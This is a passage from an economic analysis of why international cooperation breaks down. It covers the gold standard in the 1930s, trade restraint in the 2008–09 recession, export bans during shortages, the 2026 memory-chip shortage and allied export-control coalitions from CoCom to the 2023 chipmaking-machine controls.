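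The German measures froze about £70 million that Germans owed to British banks. Between 13 July and the end of that month, withdrawals drained over £50 million from the Bank of England's reserves. Eichengreen and Jeanne (2000), in *Currency Crisis and Unemployment*, stress how little the Bank did in response. It raised its interest rate to 3.5 percent on 23 July and to 4.5 percent a week later, then stopped. More than 20 percent of insured workers were unemployed, and higher rates would have put more people out of work. The Labour cabinet, unwilling to cut unemployment benefits far enough to reassure lenders, fell in August, and Britain left the gold standard in September.

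Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden followed Britain off gold within days, and Japan did so in December. As many as twenty countries left, and the countries whose currencies fell produced more than a quarter of the world's output. Their exports undercut those of countries still on gold. France put a 15 percent surcharge on British goods, Germany gave itself power to levy "equalizing" tariffs, and the traditionally free-trading Netherlands raised its duties by a quarter. Central banks that had lost money on sterling also exchanged their dollars for gold, which led the Federal Reserve to raise American interest rates in the middle of the Depression.

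The League of Nations counted the new barriers over the sixteen months from September 1931:

| Measure | Countries |
|---|---|
| General tariff increase | 23 (three of them twice) |
| General tariff reduction | 1 |
| Higher duties on particular goods | 50 |
| Import quotas, prohibitions or licensing | 32 |

The volume of world trade fell by 16 percent between the third quarters of 1931 and 1932, and by 25 percent from 1929 to 1932. Eichengreen and Irwin cite an estimate that trade barriers caused somewhat less than half of the 25 percent fall. The slump accounts for much of the rest.

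The United States left gold in April 1933 and Belgium in March 1935. France, the Netherlands and Switzerland held on until September 1936.

### Who raised barriers and who did not

Eichengreen and Irwin sort countries into four groups and show that their reactions varied a good deal with their currency policies, although the League's counts give the impression that everyone panicked alike.

| Group | Currency | Tariffs, 1928–35 | Import quotas | Exchange controls |
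|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sterling bloc (Britain, Sweden, Norway and others) | Left gold, mostly in 1931 | Small rises, except in Britain | Light use | Rare or brief, except in Denmark |
| Gold bloc (France, Belgium, Netherlands, Switzerland) | On gold until 1935 or 1936 | Clear rises in every member | Heavy use | Avoided |
| Exchange-control group (Germany, Austria, Hungary, Italy and others) | Mostly kept the official gold value | Sharp rises in Germany, Austria and Italy, but not in Hungary or Czechoslovakia | Little need for them | Central to trade policy |
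| Others (United States, Canada, Spain and others) | Never on gold, or left at other times | Varied | Light in the United States | Varied |

The Hungarian and Czechoslovak tariffs fit the pattern better than they appear to, because a government that decides who may buy foreign currency already controls imports and has little need for a tariff.

Eichengreen and Irwin then compared 40 countries, relating the change in each country's average tariff between 1928 and 1935 to how much of its currency's gold value it had kept. Their simplest estimate implies that if two countries had 10 percent tariffs in 1928, and one kept its currency's full gold value while the other let its currency fall to 60 percent of it, the first would have ended with a tariff about 4 percentage points higher. Their largest estimate implies a gap of about 17 points. All the estimates associate staying on gold with higher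 tariffs, but they are imprecise, and in the simplest comparison currency policy explains only about a tenth of the variation in tariffs.

Causation could also run the other way, if governments that cared little for free trade were also the ones that stayed on gold. To address this, Eichengreen and Irwin used two older facts that influenced the decision about gold but could not have resulted from the tariffs of the 1930s. Countries with an international financial centre feared losing business if they left gold, and countries that had suffered high inflation in the early 1920s feared its return. The link with tariffs held, and the estimates became larger. This helps but does not settle the matter, because many of the high-inflation countries were in central Europe, where the 1931 crisis hit first.

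Exchange controls are harder to compare, but their effect can be judged from imports. In 1935, countries with controls imported about 23 percent less than the change in their national output since 1929 would predict. A country whose currency falls should normally cut its imports more than one whose currency holds its value, because foreign goods become more expensive. In the 1930s the reverse happened, which is good evidence that the countries on gold were restricting trade in other ways.

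In the first version of their paper, Eichengreen and Irwin ran the same comparison for 1928 to 1932, but found no reliable link between currency policy and tariffs. They explain that many countries had only begun to change their trade policies by then. But the League had already counted dozens of countries raising duties by the end of 1932. Perhaps most governments raised barriers early on, and those off gold then had less reason to keep raising them.

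France, Switzerland and the United States all lowered tariffs after leaving gold, which supports that reading. In October 1936, a month after devaluing, France cut its tariffs by 15 to 20 percent, and Switzerland cut many of its own by more than half. The United States passed a law in 1934 that let the president lower duties by agreement with other countries, and within four years this had essentially undone the Smoot–Hawley increase. The American case is weaker evidence, because the Democrats, who favored lower tariffs, had come to power after Smoot–Hawley passed.

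Britain left gold early and gained the freedom to cut interest rates, but it still raised tariffs, with emergency duties in November 1931 and a general tariff of 10 percent in February 1932. The economist John Maynard Keynes had supported a tariff while Britain was on gold, because he saw it as the only remedy available, and he dropped the idea once Britain left. Leaving gold removed one reason for protection, but the Conservatives had wanted tariffs for decades, and the crisis brought them to power and discredited Labour, the party of free trade. Ministers also worried that foreigners would keep withdrawing money from London and that the pound would collapse, and a tariff would reduce spending abroad. A government's claim that a crisis forced it to abandon a limit should therefore be checked against what it wanted before the crisis.

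### Leaving because others expect it

Britain's last weeks on gold are also puzzling. Unemployment had risen steadily since the end of 1929, yet investors showed little fear of a devaluation until August 1931. Eichengreen and Jeanne measured that fear by the extra interest investors required to hold pounds. This was about 1 percent at the start of 1931, no higher than in some episodes of the 1920s, and rose sharply as the German crisis spread. Prices in Britain and the United States also show no sign that the pound was becoming more overvalued between 1929 and 1931.

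*Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features* (Obstfeld 1995) helps explain such sudden collapses. When investors doubt a government's promise to hold an exchange rate, known as a *peg*, their doubt makes the promise harder to keep and so helps to bring about the collapse they fear. If they see a one-in-ten chance that a currency will lose 20 percent of its value within three months, they expect to lose 2 percent on average and ask for that much extra interest over those months, or about 8 percentage points a year. Interest rates that high slow the economy and raise unemployment, which gives the government more reason to give up the peg.

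Suppose leaving the peg would do a government 10 units of harm by damaging its reputation. The government stays as long as staying does less harm than that, and an attack by investors adds 6 units to the harm of staying.

| Unemployment | Cost of staying, investors calm | Cost of staying, investors expect exit | What the government does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 8 | Stays in either case |
| High | 6 | 12 | Stays if investors are calm, leaves if they are not |
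| Very high | 11 | 17 | Leaves in either case |

In the middle row, whichever outcome investors expect is the one that happens. High unemployment makes the peg vulnerable to a scare that it would survive in a healthier economy, but does not end the peg by itself. Britain in 1931 fits this row fairly well, but this does not prove that the crisis was self-fulfilling, because the German measures did real damage by freezing British assets as well as frightening investors.

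Economists argued about the same question after the European currency crisis of 1992. Members of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism had promised to keep their currencies within narrow bands against one another. On 16 September the British government raised its interest rate from 10 to 12 percent, announced a further rise to 15, and left the mechanism that evening. Sweden, which had tied its currency to the system without being a member, briefly raised its central bank's overnight rate to 500 percent and abandoned the peg two months later. *The Mirage of Fixed Exchange Rates* (1995) argues that rich countries' central banks have ample reserves to defeat an attack, but that defending a peg investors do not believe in can do great harm to the rest of the economy. On this view, Britain had enough money to defend its peg but was unwilling to accept the economic damage.

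*Speculative Attacks on Pegged Exchange Rates* (1994) examined crises in 22 countries between 1967 and 1992. Outside the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, economic conditions around a crisis differed clearly from those in calm periods. Inside it, the study found few significant differences, as one would expect if fear itself was a major cause of the crises. But investors may also have been reacting to troubles they expected, which would not yet appear in the figures. Three decades later, according to the Banque de France's *Imported or Home Grown*, economists still disagreed about the cause. Some blame weak policies, citing an overvalued pound and large Italian debts. Others blame the fragility of any peg when money can move freely, and point to shocks like Denmark's vote against the Maastricht Treaty in June 1992.

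### Whether leaving was the mistake

Leaving gold appears to have helped countries recover. Britain, which left in 1931, had a relatively mild recession and an early recovery, while France's slump continued until it left in 1936. Eichengreen and Sachs (1985), in *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s*, concluded that the countries that devalued benefited from it. Mitchener and Wandschneider (2014), in *Capital Controls and Recovery from the Financial Crisis of the 1930s*, found that exchange controls slowed the loss of gold in the following year but did not speed up recovery compared with leaving gold and letting the currency float.

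Each country that left the gold standard hurt those that stayed, by undercutting their exports and drawing away their gold. But Eichengreen and Sachs argue that recovery would have come sooner if more countries had devalued, and had done it together. They reject the usual conclusion that devaluation was a selfish policy that left the world no better off. In the model's terms, R had risen above C, because all the members would have been better off outside the agreement than inside it. The agreement then cannot enforce itself, however patient the members are, and there is no good reason to want it to.

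Much of the damage came from countries leaving the gold standard one at a time. Eichengreen and Irwin argue that the best response would have been for all countries to lower the amount of gold they held against their money, which would have let them expand credit without any currency falling against another. By 1936 countries had individually reached roughly this position, and exchange rates between them were largely back where they had started. But over the intervening five years, each departure had given the countries still on gold a new reason to raise trade barriers.

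Governments may never have been able to leave gold together. They disagreed about what had caused the slump, and those that remembered high inflation saw looser money as the danger. Eichengreen and Irwin concede that some countries had powerful historical reasons to refuse. Governments had more room to act in the 2008–09 recession, when they could use both interest rates and public spending, and they mostly kept trade open.

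### Gold and chips

Restricting exports of chipmaking machines reduces their makers' sales, but it does not stop a central bank from cutting interest rates or a government from spending more. An ordinary recession therefore gives governments much less reason to abandon a chip limit than the Depression gave them to leave the gold standard. The pressure to abandon the limit comes mainly from the companies that lose sales. That could change if the target country withholds something the whole economy needs, as Beijing did when it restricted rare earths before the truce of October 2025.

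Self-fulfilling exits should also be slower from a chip coalition than from the gold standard. An investor can sell a currency within minutes, and the sale makes the peg more expensive to defend. Nobody can attack a chip coalition this way. But a machine maker that expects a foreign competitor to get permission to sell will press for its own licences before it loses the customer, and its government has less reason to refuse. Doubt about one member can still spread to the others, but over months instead of days.

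The case for leaving gold applies least well to chip limits. Countries on the gold standard had given up a tool for managing their own economies, and they regained it when they left. When the members of a supplier coalition leave together, they regain their sales, but the target also gets the input they meant to deny it. Leaving together is better for them only if those sales, and relief from the limit's other burdens, are worth more than the denial. A mistaken exit is also harder to reverse, because a chipmaker can keep using a delivered machine for years, whereas France could raise its tariffs again within weeks of lowering them.

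## Shared recessions, isolated recessions and shortages

Nearly every country was in a slump in the early 1930s, and most of them raised trade barriers. The recession of 2008–09 was almost as widespread, yet most governments kept trade open. In November 2008 the G20, a group of large economies, pledged not to raise new trade barriers or impose new export restrictions. A year later the World Trade Organization (WTO) reported that no member had "retreated into widespread trade restriction or protectionism", according to Baccini and Kim's *Preventing protectionism* (2012).

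Governments held back more than the rules required. Davis and Pelc (2017) note in *Cooperation in Hard Times* that a WTO member may impose *trade remedies*, such as antidumping duties and safeguards, once it shows that imports have injured an industry, which is easier to show in a recession. Many members also charge tariffs well below their agreed ceilings. On average they could have added 18 percentage points immediately, and an estimate that Davis and Pelc cite suggests that raising every tariff to its ceiling would cut world trade by 7.7 percent.

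### Why a shared slump can strengthen restraint

A government that is alone in a slump has good reason to protect its industries. Its partners are healthy and may tolerate a few new duties, and its exporters still have customers abroad. In a shared slump, its partners' industries are demanding protection too, so a new duty is more likely to provoke one in return. Closed markets also do more harm, because selling abroad is one of the few ways to recover when people at home are buying less. Governments therefore hold back out of self-interest rather than sympathy for their partners, which Davis and Pelc call "strategic self-restraint".

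In the earlier example, with C = 10, R = 4, T = 16 and δ = 0.6, a country gained 6 by cheating and later lost 9. Suppose a slump in that country alone makes a tariff worth 4 more to its government, because jobs are scarcer. The gain rises to 10, which exceeds the later loss, and the agreement fails. If its partners are also in a slump, the gain is still 10, but a tariff war now closes the export markets that everyone needs in order to recover. If that lowers R from 4 to 2, the later loss rises to 12 and the agreement holds.

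Fear alone can break this restraint, as it can break a currency peg, because no government wants to be the last open market and receive other countries' unsold goods. Davis and Pelc think public monitoring helped governments keep their markets open in 2008–09, when the WTO, the World Bank and a new watchdog, Global Trade Alert, all published lists of trade measures.

They also think that memories of the Smoot–Hawley tariff helped. Pascal Lamy, then head of the WTO, kept a photograph of its two sponsors in his office as a warning to visitors. Members of the US Congress mentioned the tariff most often in 1997 and 2009, when crises were spreading across many countries. Mentions did not rise in the same way during the American recession of 2001.

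### Testing the idea on 29 countries

Davis and Pelc tested the argument on 29 countries, counting the European Union as one, from 1996 to 2011. They divided imports into about 5,000 narrow products, such as fresh apples or refrigerators, and recorded whether each country opened at least one trade-remedy investigation into each product in each year. They counted investigations because investigations reduce trade even when no duty follows.

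They built a crisis index from 0 to 6 for each country and year, with one point each for a banking, currency, domestic debt, foreign debt, inflation or stock market crisis under way. The United States scored 2 in 2008, Argentina 5 in 2002 and Indonesia 6 in 1998. A second index averaged the scores of all other countries, weighted by the size of their economies. They estimated how the two indices interacted, allowing for each product's import volume, the exchange rate and lasting differences between countries and products. Controlling for import volume matters because trade shrinks in a world recession, so there might have been fewer investigations simply because there were fewer imports to complain about.

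The table gives their estimates for products that had come under investigation at least once.

| Crisis at home | Crisis in the rest of the world | Change in the chance of an investigation, against no crisis anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | None | Up 10 percentage points |
| None | Severe | Up 8 percentage points |
| Severe | Severe | Down 2 percentage points |

When the rest of the world was calm, each extra point on a country's own index raised the chance of an investigation by 2.2 percentage points. This effect shrank as conditions elsewhere worsened, and the coefficients imply that it reached zero at a world index of about 0.055. The estimates cover world index values up to 0.12. They are imprecise at the extremes, so the small fall in the last row matters less than the absence of a rise. In a broader sample that included products never investigated, a one-standard-deviation rise in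 the world index cut the chance of an investigation by 40 percent for a country whose own index was 5.

The middle row of the table shows that healthy countries opened more investigations when other countries were in crisis, probably because producers in those countries sold their surplus abroad cheaply. This is a useful check on the theory, because if governments had held back out of sympathy, investigations should have fallen everywhere.

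The same reasoning helps explain why governments opened more investigations in 1999 and 2001 than in 2008, a difference Davis and Pelc attribute to how widely each crisis was shared. Investigations peaked after the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, not during it, and the 2001 downturn, which followed the collapse of technology shares, was mild and limited to fewer countries. But the United States alone opened 903 investigations in 2001, about half that year's total. The count treats each product separately, so a single broad case, like the one the United States opened on steel that year, adds many investigations.

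The argument also holds for the years before 2008 alone and, more weakly, without the United States and the EU. In a separate sample of 43 countries, it holds for large tariff increases that stayed within a country's ceiling. Crises among a country's main trading partners mattered no more than crises worldwide, which suggests that governments feared a general collapse of trade as much as retaliation from a particular partner.

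Two of Davis and Pelc's results do not fit the theory well. When they used recessions instead of their crisis index, a country that was alone in recession was less likely to raise tariffs steeply, although the theory predicts that it would be more likely. When they examined the six kinds of crisis separately, banking crises showed the opposite of the general pattern, with more protection when many countries had them at once. The 2008 crisis was mainly a banking crisis, so the general pattern is a less reliable guide to that year than it first appears. Davis and Pelc also could not observe governments coordinating, so they inferred it from what governments did.

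### Other explanations for the calm of 2008–09

The economist Andrew Rose argued in 2013 that trade policy had stayed calm because economists had persuaded governments of the case for free trade. According to an Economics Observatory survey of the evidence, he looked at many kinds of trade policy in 180 countries and found that most had not become more restrictive in recessions since the Second World War. Davis and Pelc object that countries in isolated crises kept protecting their industries, which a general conversion to free trade would have stopped. The trade war that the United States and China began in 2018, while both economies were growing, is also hard to reconcile with Rose's view.

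Kishore Gawande, Bernard Hoekman and Yue Cui argued that as supply chains spread across borders, fewer companies wanted protection, because a company that imports parts loses from a tariff on them. This is a plausible reason for the difference between 2008 and the 1930s. It explains the difference between 2001 and 2008 less well, because supply chains spread gradually while the number of new cases jumped up and down.

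Baccini and Kim emphasise international institutions. They compared pairs drawn from 158 countries during the crisis and found that governments imposed fewer harmful trade measures on partners with whom they shared more than a threshold number of memberships in international organisations. WTO membership had a particularly strong effect. Countries that join many organisations may already have been friendlier to trade, which is hard to rule out by comparing countries within a single crisis. Their account also fits with strategic self-restraint, since the organisations supplied the information about who was raising barriers.

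In Bagwell and Staiger's theory, a slump leaves less trade to lose in a tariff war, so a worldwide slump should bring more protection. Davis and Pelc regard 2008–09 as evidence against this, but the theory also predicts restraint if governments expected trade to recover within a year or two. A lasting world slump would be a better test of the two theories, but the 1930s are a poor one because of the gold standard.

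These findings concern tariffs. A shared recession makes a tariff war less attractive, but it may make resuming sales more attractive to a coalition that withholds chipmaking machines. If the Netherlands taxes Japanese goods in a shared slump, Japan can tax Dutch goods, and both end up worse off. If the Netherlands sells machines to China, Japan's simplest response is to sell some too, which undermines the coalition's purpose but brings both countries orders when they most need them.

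### Why shortages spread from one country to the next

In a shortage, governments want to keep goods in the country instead of keeping imports out. Restraint means continuing to export, and defection means banning exports. A ban lowers the price at home, because goods that would have been exported are sold locally, and raises it everywhere else. Each government that still exports then has a stronger reason to ban exports too.

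Suppose a bad harvest raises the world price of grain by 20 percent, and each 1 percent cut in world exports adds another 5 percentage points. Three countries each supply 5 percent of the grain traded, and their governments will ban exports if the price rises by more than 15, 40 and 60 percent respectively. The first government bans exports at once, which takes the increase to 45 percent. This exceeds the second government's limit, and its ban takes the increase to 70 percent. The third government then bans exports too, taking the increase to 95 percent. If the first government had not banned exports, the increase would have stayed at 20 percent and the other two would not have acted.

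Fear of retaliation restrains governments in a recession but is weak in a food shortage. A ban on food exports hurts importers, which have no grain of their own to withhold and need the remaining sellers' goodwill. WTO rules are also loose, allowing members to tax exports and to temporarily ban exports of food and other essential products.

During the food crisis of 2007–08, the prices of many cereals rose 40 percent above their January 2007 level, according to the Economics Observatory. Many low- and middle-income producers kept prices steadier at home by taxing or restricting exports, which made world prices more volatile and hurt countries that import food. Rice was the extreme case, although the world harvest had not failed. India began restricting exports in October 2007, and Vietnam stopped new export contracts the following spring. Importers rushed to buy before other exporters did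 the same, and the price of Thai rice rose from under $400 a tonne in January 2008 to more than $900 that spring. The price began to fall after Japan said in May that it might release rice from its stocks. Little or none of that rice left Japan, so expectations of further bans had evidently been holding up the price.

In 2020 the same thing happened with medical supplies. Germany banned exports of masks and other protective equipment on 4 March, while Italy, its EU partner, was facing Europe's worst outbreak. By late April the WTO counted 80 countries and customs territories that had restricted exports because of the pandemic.

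| Restriction | Began | Ended or eased | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, ordinary rice | October 2007 (total ban from April 2008) | September 2011 | Nearly four years |
| Vietnam, new rice export contracts | March 2008 | Mid-2008 | About three months |
| Germany, protective equipment | 4 March 2020 | 19 March 2020 | 15 days |
| EU, protective equipment leaving the bloc | 15 March 2020 | Late May 2020 | About ten weeks |
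| India, the drug hydroxychloroquine | 25 March 2020 | 7 April 2020 (in part) | 13 days |

India's rice ban outlasted the price spike by about three years. Cheap rice at home was popular, and no importer could penalize India for the ban. Germany dropped its mask ban after the European Commission arranged for members to restrict exports only to countries outside the EU. India eased its drug ban the day after President Trump spoke of possible retaliation. These two short bans suggest that outside pressure can work even in a shortage when the buyer is powerful or the exporter belongs to a group it values. They are weak evidence on their own, because factories also raised their output of masks within weeks, whereas a new rice crop takes months.

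### The memory-chip shortage of 2026

Computers need memory chips as well as processors. DRAM holds the data a computer is working on, and NAND flash keeps data when the power is off. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked DRAM chips. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and the American company Micron control about 90 percent of the DRAM market, according to The Wire China's *Amid A Global Memory Chip Supply Crunch, Is China the Answer?* (2026). As demand from AI data centres grew, the three companies shifted production towards the most advanced memory and made less of the ordinary kind used in phones and televisions.

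The contract price of a common 16-gigabit DRAM chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% surge* (2026). Worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369 percent higher than a year before, almost entirely because of higher prices, as the industry had shipped only about 4 percent more memory.

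Companies rationed the DRAM supply themselves. Big cloud providers signed multi-year contracts and then ordered more, and contracts with price caps covered nearly half of all purchases by the end of the year, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026), a Taiwanese report on figures from the market researcher TrendForce. Shipments of phones and personal computers fell by about 20 percent. The long contracts were a little like the rush for rice in 2008, since each buyer that secured its supply left less for those still looking.

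*The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Washington bars Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron from selling HBM to China. The shortage should reduce what the three companies lose by obeying this ban, because they can sell everything they make to other customers at very high prices. SK Hynix earned an operating margin of almost 80 percent in the third quarter. In the model's terms, the payoff from breaking the limit (T) has moved closer to the payoff from keeping it (C).

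Washington also discourages American companies from buying Chinese memory, and avoiding it becomes much more expensive during a shortage. China's two main producers are CXMT, which makes DRAM, and YMTC, which makes NAND. The Pentagon lists both as Chinese military companies, a label that does not prohibit commercial purchases. As Stanciuc explains in *Why the US cannot stop Apple buying Chinese memory chips* (2026), YMTC is on the Entity List and CXMT is not, but an American company needs a licence to share product information with either. Suppliers need that information to make custom parts but not to sell standard memory, so American companies can buy standard memory from both without a licence.

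Personal computer makers were the first to turn to Chinese memory. *Why HP, Dell and others PC makers are exploring Chinese memory chips* (Singh, 2026), citing Nikkei Asia, reports that in February 2026 HP was testing CXMT's memory and Dell was evaluating it. HP planned to use the chips in products sold outside the United States if the shortage persisted until about the middle of the year. TechRadar's *Global memory shortage forces top PC makers like HP and Asus* reports that by August HP and Taiwan's Asus and Acer had begun shipping small volumes of CXMT memory in a handful of notebook models sold outside the United States. This account rests on Nikkei's unnamed sources, who said the companies also worried about offending their three main suppliers.

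In June, after raising MacBook and iPad prices because of memory costs, Apple asked the government for an assurance that CXMT would not be added to the Entity List, but did not get one. In July, members of Congress asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ban imports of Chinese memory and to press allies to do the same, as Shilov reports in *Lawmakers want US government to ban memory chips from China* (2026). Later that month, senators from both parties, led by Jim Banks and Chuck Schumer, asked Apple to commit by 21 August to dropping its plans to buy Chinese memory, according to *US Lawmakers Warn Apple on Chinese Memory Chips* (2026). In August, Lutnick said publicly that the administration was "not in favor" of the purchases and that he had told Apple so.

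At the end of September, Apple was still considering CXMT as a memory supplier and had reportedly tested its DRAM for devices sold in China, according to *CEO Baru Apple John Ternus Ditekan Washington Soal Cip Memori Tiongkok* (2026). The Pentagon had not withdrawn its designation of CXMT, which sued in August to have it removed, AppleInsider reports in *Potential Apple RAM supplier CXMT sues feds* (2026).

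A fivefold rise in price therefore only slightly weakened companies' avoidance of Chinese memory. A few companies bought small amounts for sale abroad, and the American government did not relax its position. No rule prevented companies from buying more standard chips, so the main deterrents were probably the threat of future rules and the buyers' dependence on their existing suppliers. Apple's request for an assurance supports this explanation, because a company that redesigns its supply chain around CXMT could lose that supplier through a single change to the Entity List.

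Both sides of the American debate over buying from CXMT have a serious case. Apple and the computer makers are paying several times as much for a standard part and passing some of the cost on to customers. In Qi's *Apple reportedly seeks clearance to source CXMT chips* (2026), the state-run Global Times argued that Washington's blacklists had become "self-imposed shackles" on American industry. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, told The Wire China that cheap Chinese chips would erode America's industrial base and leave it more dependent on China. Buying from CXMT would relieve a shortage that may last a few years, but the dependence Goodrich fears could last much longer.

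CXMT has prospered with few Western customers. Its share of world DRAM revenue rose from 5 percent to 9 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026), and it raised 66.6 billion yuan in a share sale in July. Tom's Hardware reports that it made a profit of 132 billion yuan in the first nine months of the year, after losing 5.28 billion in the same months of 2025, and that plants it is building or planning could double its capacity to more than 600,000 wafers a month. High prices during the shortage have paid for much of this expansion, despite American controls on chipmaking equipment that are meant to slow companies like CXMT. It still lacks the EUV machines that its foreign rivals use.

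Falling prices would reverse the pressure on the two limits. TrendForce's main forecast has ordinary DRAM prices levelling off in the second half of 2027 and falling in 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下* (2026), although the manufacturers themselves expect supply to stay tight into 2028 or beyond. If prices fell, Western buyers would have less reason to buy Chinese memory. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would have new factories to fill, and the Chinese customers they are not allowed to supply with HBM would be worth more to them.

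## Unequal costs among allied suppliers, from the Cold War to chipmaking machines

The agreements modelled so far gave every party the same payoffs, but members of a supplier coalition rarely share costs and benefits evenly. Usually one government cares far more than the others about denying the target supplies, because it regards the target as its main rival, while companies in the other countries lose many of the sales. A shock that makes those sales more valuable can then lead one member to leave while the rest still prefer to stay.

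### How one exception leads to the next

Each member has its own version of the condition for a self-enforcing agreement, and a coalition fails when any important member stops meeting it. Suppose a leader and two allies all make machines that a rival country wants. A member's payoff from mutual restraint (C) is now mainly the value its government places on denying the rival those machines. Its payoff from selling, alone (T) or alongside the others (R), is mainly revenue. The discount factor is still 0.6.

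| Member | C | T | R | Gain from cheating now | Later loss | Keeps the agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 12 | 8 | 4 | −4 | 12 | Yes |
| Ally A | 10 | 15 | 6 | 5 | 6 | Yes |
| Ally B | 7 | 15 | 6 | 8 | 1.5 | No |

To keep B in the coalition, the leader lets it sell some older machines, which raises B's payoff from staying to 10. B now faces the same figures as A and stays. But the rival has gained some machines, so the denial is worth less to A. If A's payoff falls from 10 to 9, its gain from cheating rises to 6 and its later loss falls to 4.5, so A wants an exception too.

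The agreement is worth 8 more per round to the leader than open selling, so the leader could instead compensate B in some other way. Granting B an exception is easier because it costs the leader's budget nothing. But once the leader has allowed one ally's sales, it has trouble explaining to another ally why similar sales are too dangerous.

### CoCom and Britain's break over China

The longest test of such a coalition is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. The political scientists Lind and Mastanduno write in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that CoCom remained a "gentlemen's agreement" rather than a treaty because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. Officials met regularly in Paris to negotiate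 common lists of banned goods, and a member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask the others for an exception.

The first serious break concerned China. During the Korean War, in which Chinese troops fought American and British ones, the members set up a sister committee, ChinCom, and banned the export of about 200 more kinds of goods to China than to the Soviet Union. After the armistice of 1953, this "China differential" was hard to defend, because the Soviet Union could buy the goods and pass them on to China. Britain also had more to lose from it than the United States did, because its economy relied on exports and its colony Hong Kong depended on trade with the mainland.

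In 1956 Britain told its partners that it would use the exceptions procedure more freely. In May 1957, after talks on a shorter list had failed, it announced that it would treat China like the Soviet Union, and most other members did the same within months. The United States kept its own embargo on China until the early 1970s but did not punish Britain.

By the standard set out earlier, Britain openly defected, with warning, from a limit that others relied on. This was also arguably a sound correction, since Britain left only the part of the arrangement that cost it most and protected least. Lind and Mastanduno judge that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when members had settled on a narrow embargo of militarily significant goods. In the terms of the example, a shorter list removes the goods for which an ally's C is closest to its R.

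### Thousands of exceptions

In the 1970s the superpowers pursued détente, a deliberate easing of tension, and denying technology to the Soviet Union seemed less urgent. CoCom's rules allowed a member to sell a listed item if it could show that the item had lost its military significance or was unlikely to have a military use. Members eventually requested thousands of these exceptions a year.

The United States cared most about the embargo, but it too requested exceptions. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably helped Soviet engineers improve the guidance of their ballistic missiles. As American requests multiplied, so did those of other members, and Lind and Mastanduno report that some governments simply ignored the rules. The sequence fits the model, but détente changed every member's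 view of the threat at about the same time, so requests would have risen even if members had not been copying one another.

### The pipeline sanctions of 1982

In the early 1980s, West European companies were helping to build a pipeline to carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American companies from supplying equipment for the project. In June 1982 he extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to European companies that made equipment under American licences.

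CoCom's common list did not cover this equipment, so the allies had not broken its rules. Washington had widened the limit on its own and then demanded compliance. The costs also fell unevenly, because European factories stood to lose contracts during a recession while the United States, which had lifted its grain embargo the year before, kept selling grain to the Soviet Union. British companies laid off workers, and Margaret Thatcher, usually Reagan's closest ally, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." European governments told their companies to ignore the ban and fulfil their contracts. Reagan withdrew it in November, and it had almost no effect on the Soviet project.

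### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the French precedent

In 1987 American analysts concluded that advanced new propellers had made Soviet submarines quieter and harder for NATO to track. Investigators traced the propellers to computer-controlled milling machines at a Leningrad shipyard. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, and a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba had sold this equipment to the Soviet Union in the early 1980s, violating CoCom rules.

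Toshiba at first refused Soviet requests but, according to Lind and Mastanduno, reconsidered after learning that French companies were selling the Soviet Union similar machines, also against the rules. French officials later defended those sales by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" the CoCom limits, that détente was in fashion at the time, and that CoCom did not work very well anyway. As the last excuse shows most plainly, each violation gave the next seller a reason to think that restraint was pointless.

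Toshiba was in the position labeled S in the prisoner's dilemma, holding back while a competitor took the orders. This was true whether or not it cared about submarines. Congress responded with trade penalties against both companies, and Toshiba's two top executives resigned. Soviet submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived, so it is uncertain how much the sale contributed.

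### What CoCom delayed

Estimates of CoCom's effect come mostly from American officials. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had run the Defense Department's export controls, estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. In the 1980s the department used documents from a Soviet defector, code-named Farewell, to estimate how much the Soviet Union had gained from acquiring Western technology. It concluded that the American lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later.

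Mountain estimated what the controls achieved, while the later estimate covers what leaks undid and suggests that evasion shortened the West's lead by roughly six years. Both sources had a stake in the answer, since Mountain was assessing his own programme and the Pentagon of the 1980s wanted stricter enforcement. A CIA official testified in 1982 that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology the Soviet Union possessed. This implies that exceptions and allied sales were a smaller channel than theft, at least for that kind of technology.

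Philip Hanson, whom Lind and Mastanduno cite as the authority on the subject, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. Lind and Mastanduno give more weight to central planning. Soviet managers had production quotas to meet and little reason to adopt new methods, so factories often failed to make good use of machines they had bought or stolen. If they are right, CoCom's record overstates how much the same controls would hold back a country whose companies absorb foreign technology well, as China's do.

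### The controls of 2023 and the rush before them

In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding with Washington to restrict exports of chipmaking machines, three months after the United States had restricted its own. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch agreed only "under significant duress", knowing that Washington could otherwise use its extraterritorial rules. Japan's licence requirements took effect on 23 July 2023 and the Dutch ones on 1 September. Chinese chipmakers could anticipate these restrictions from the American announcement, and had more than nine months after it to buy from Japan and almost eleven to buy from the Netherlands.

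Chinese buyers used the delay to buy more machines. According to ASML's quarterly results, China's share of its machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 24 percent in the second and 46 percent in the third. ASML said it was filling older orders as other customers delayed theirs, which is probably part of the explanation. CoCom's decisions applied to all members at once, which prevented this kind of gap.

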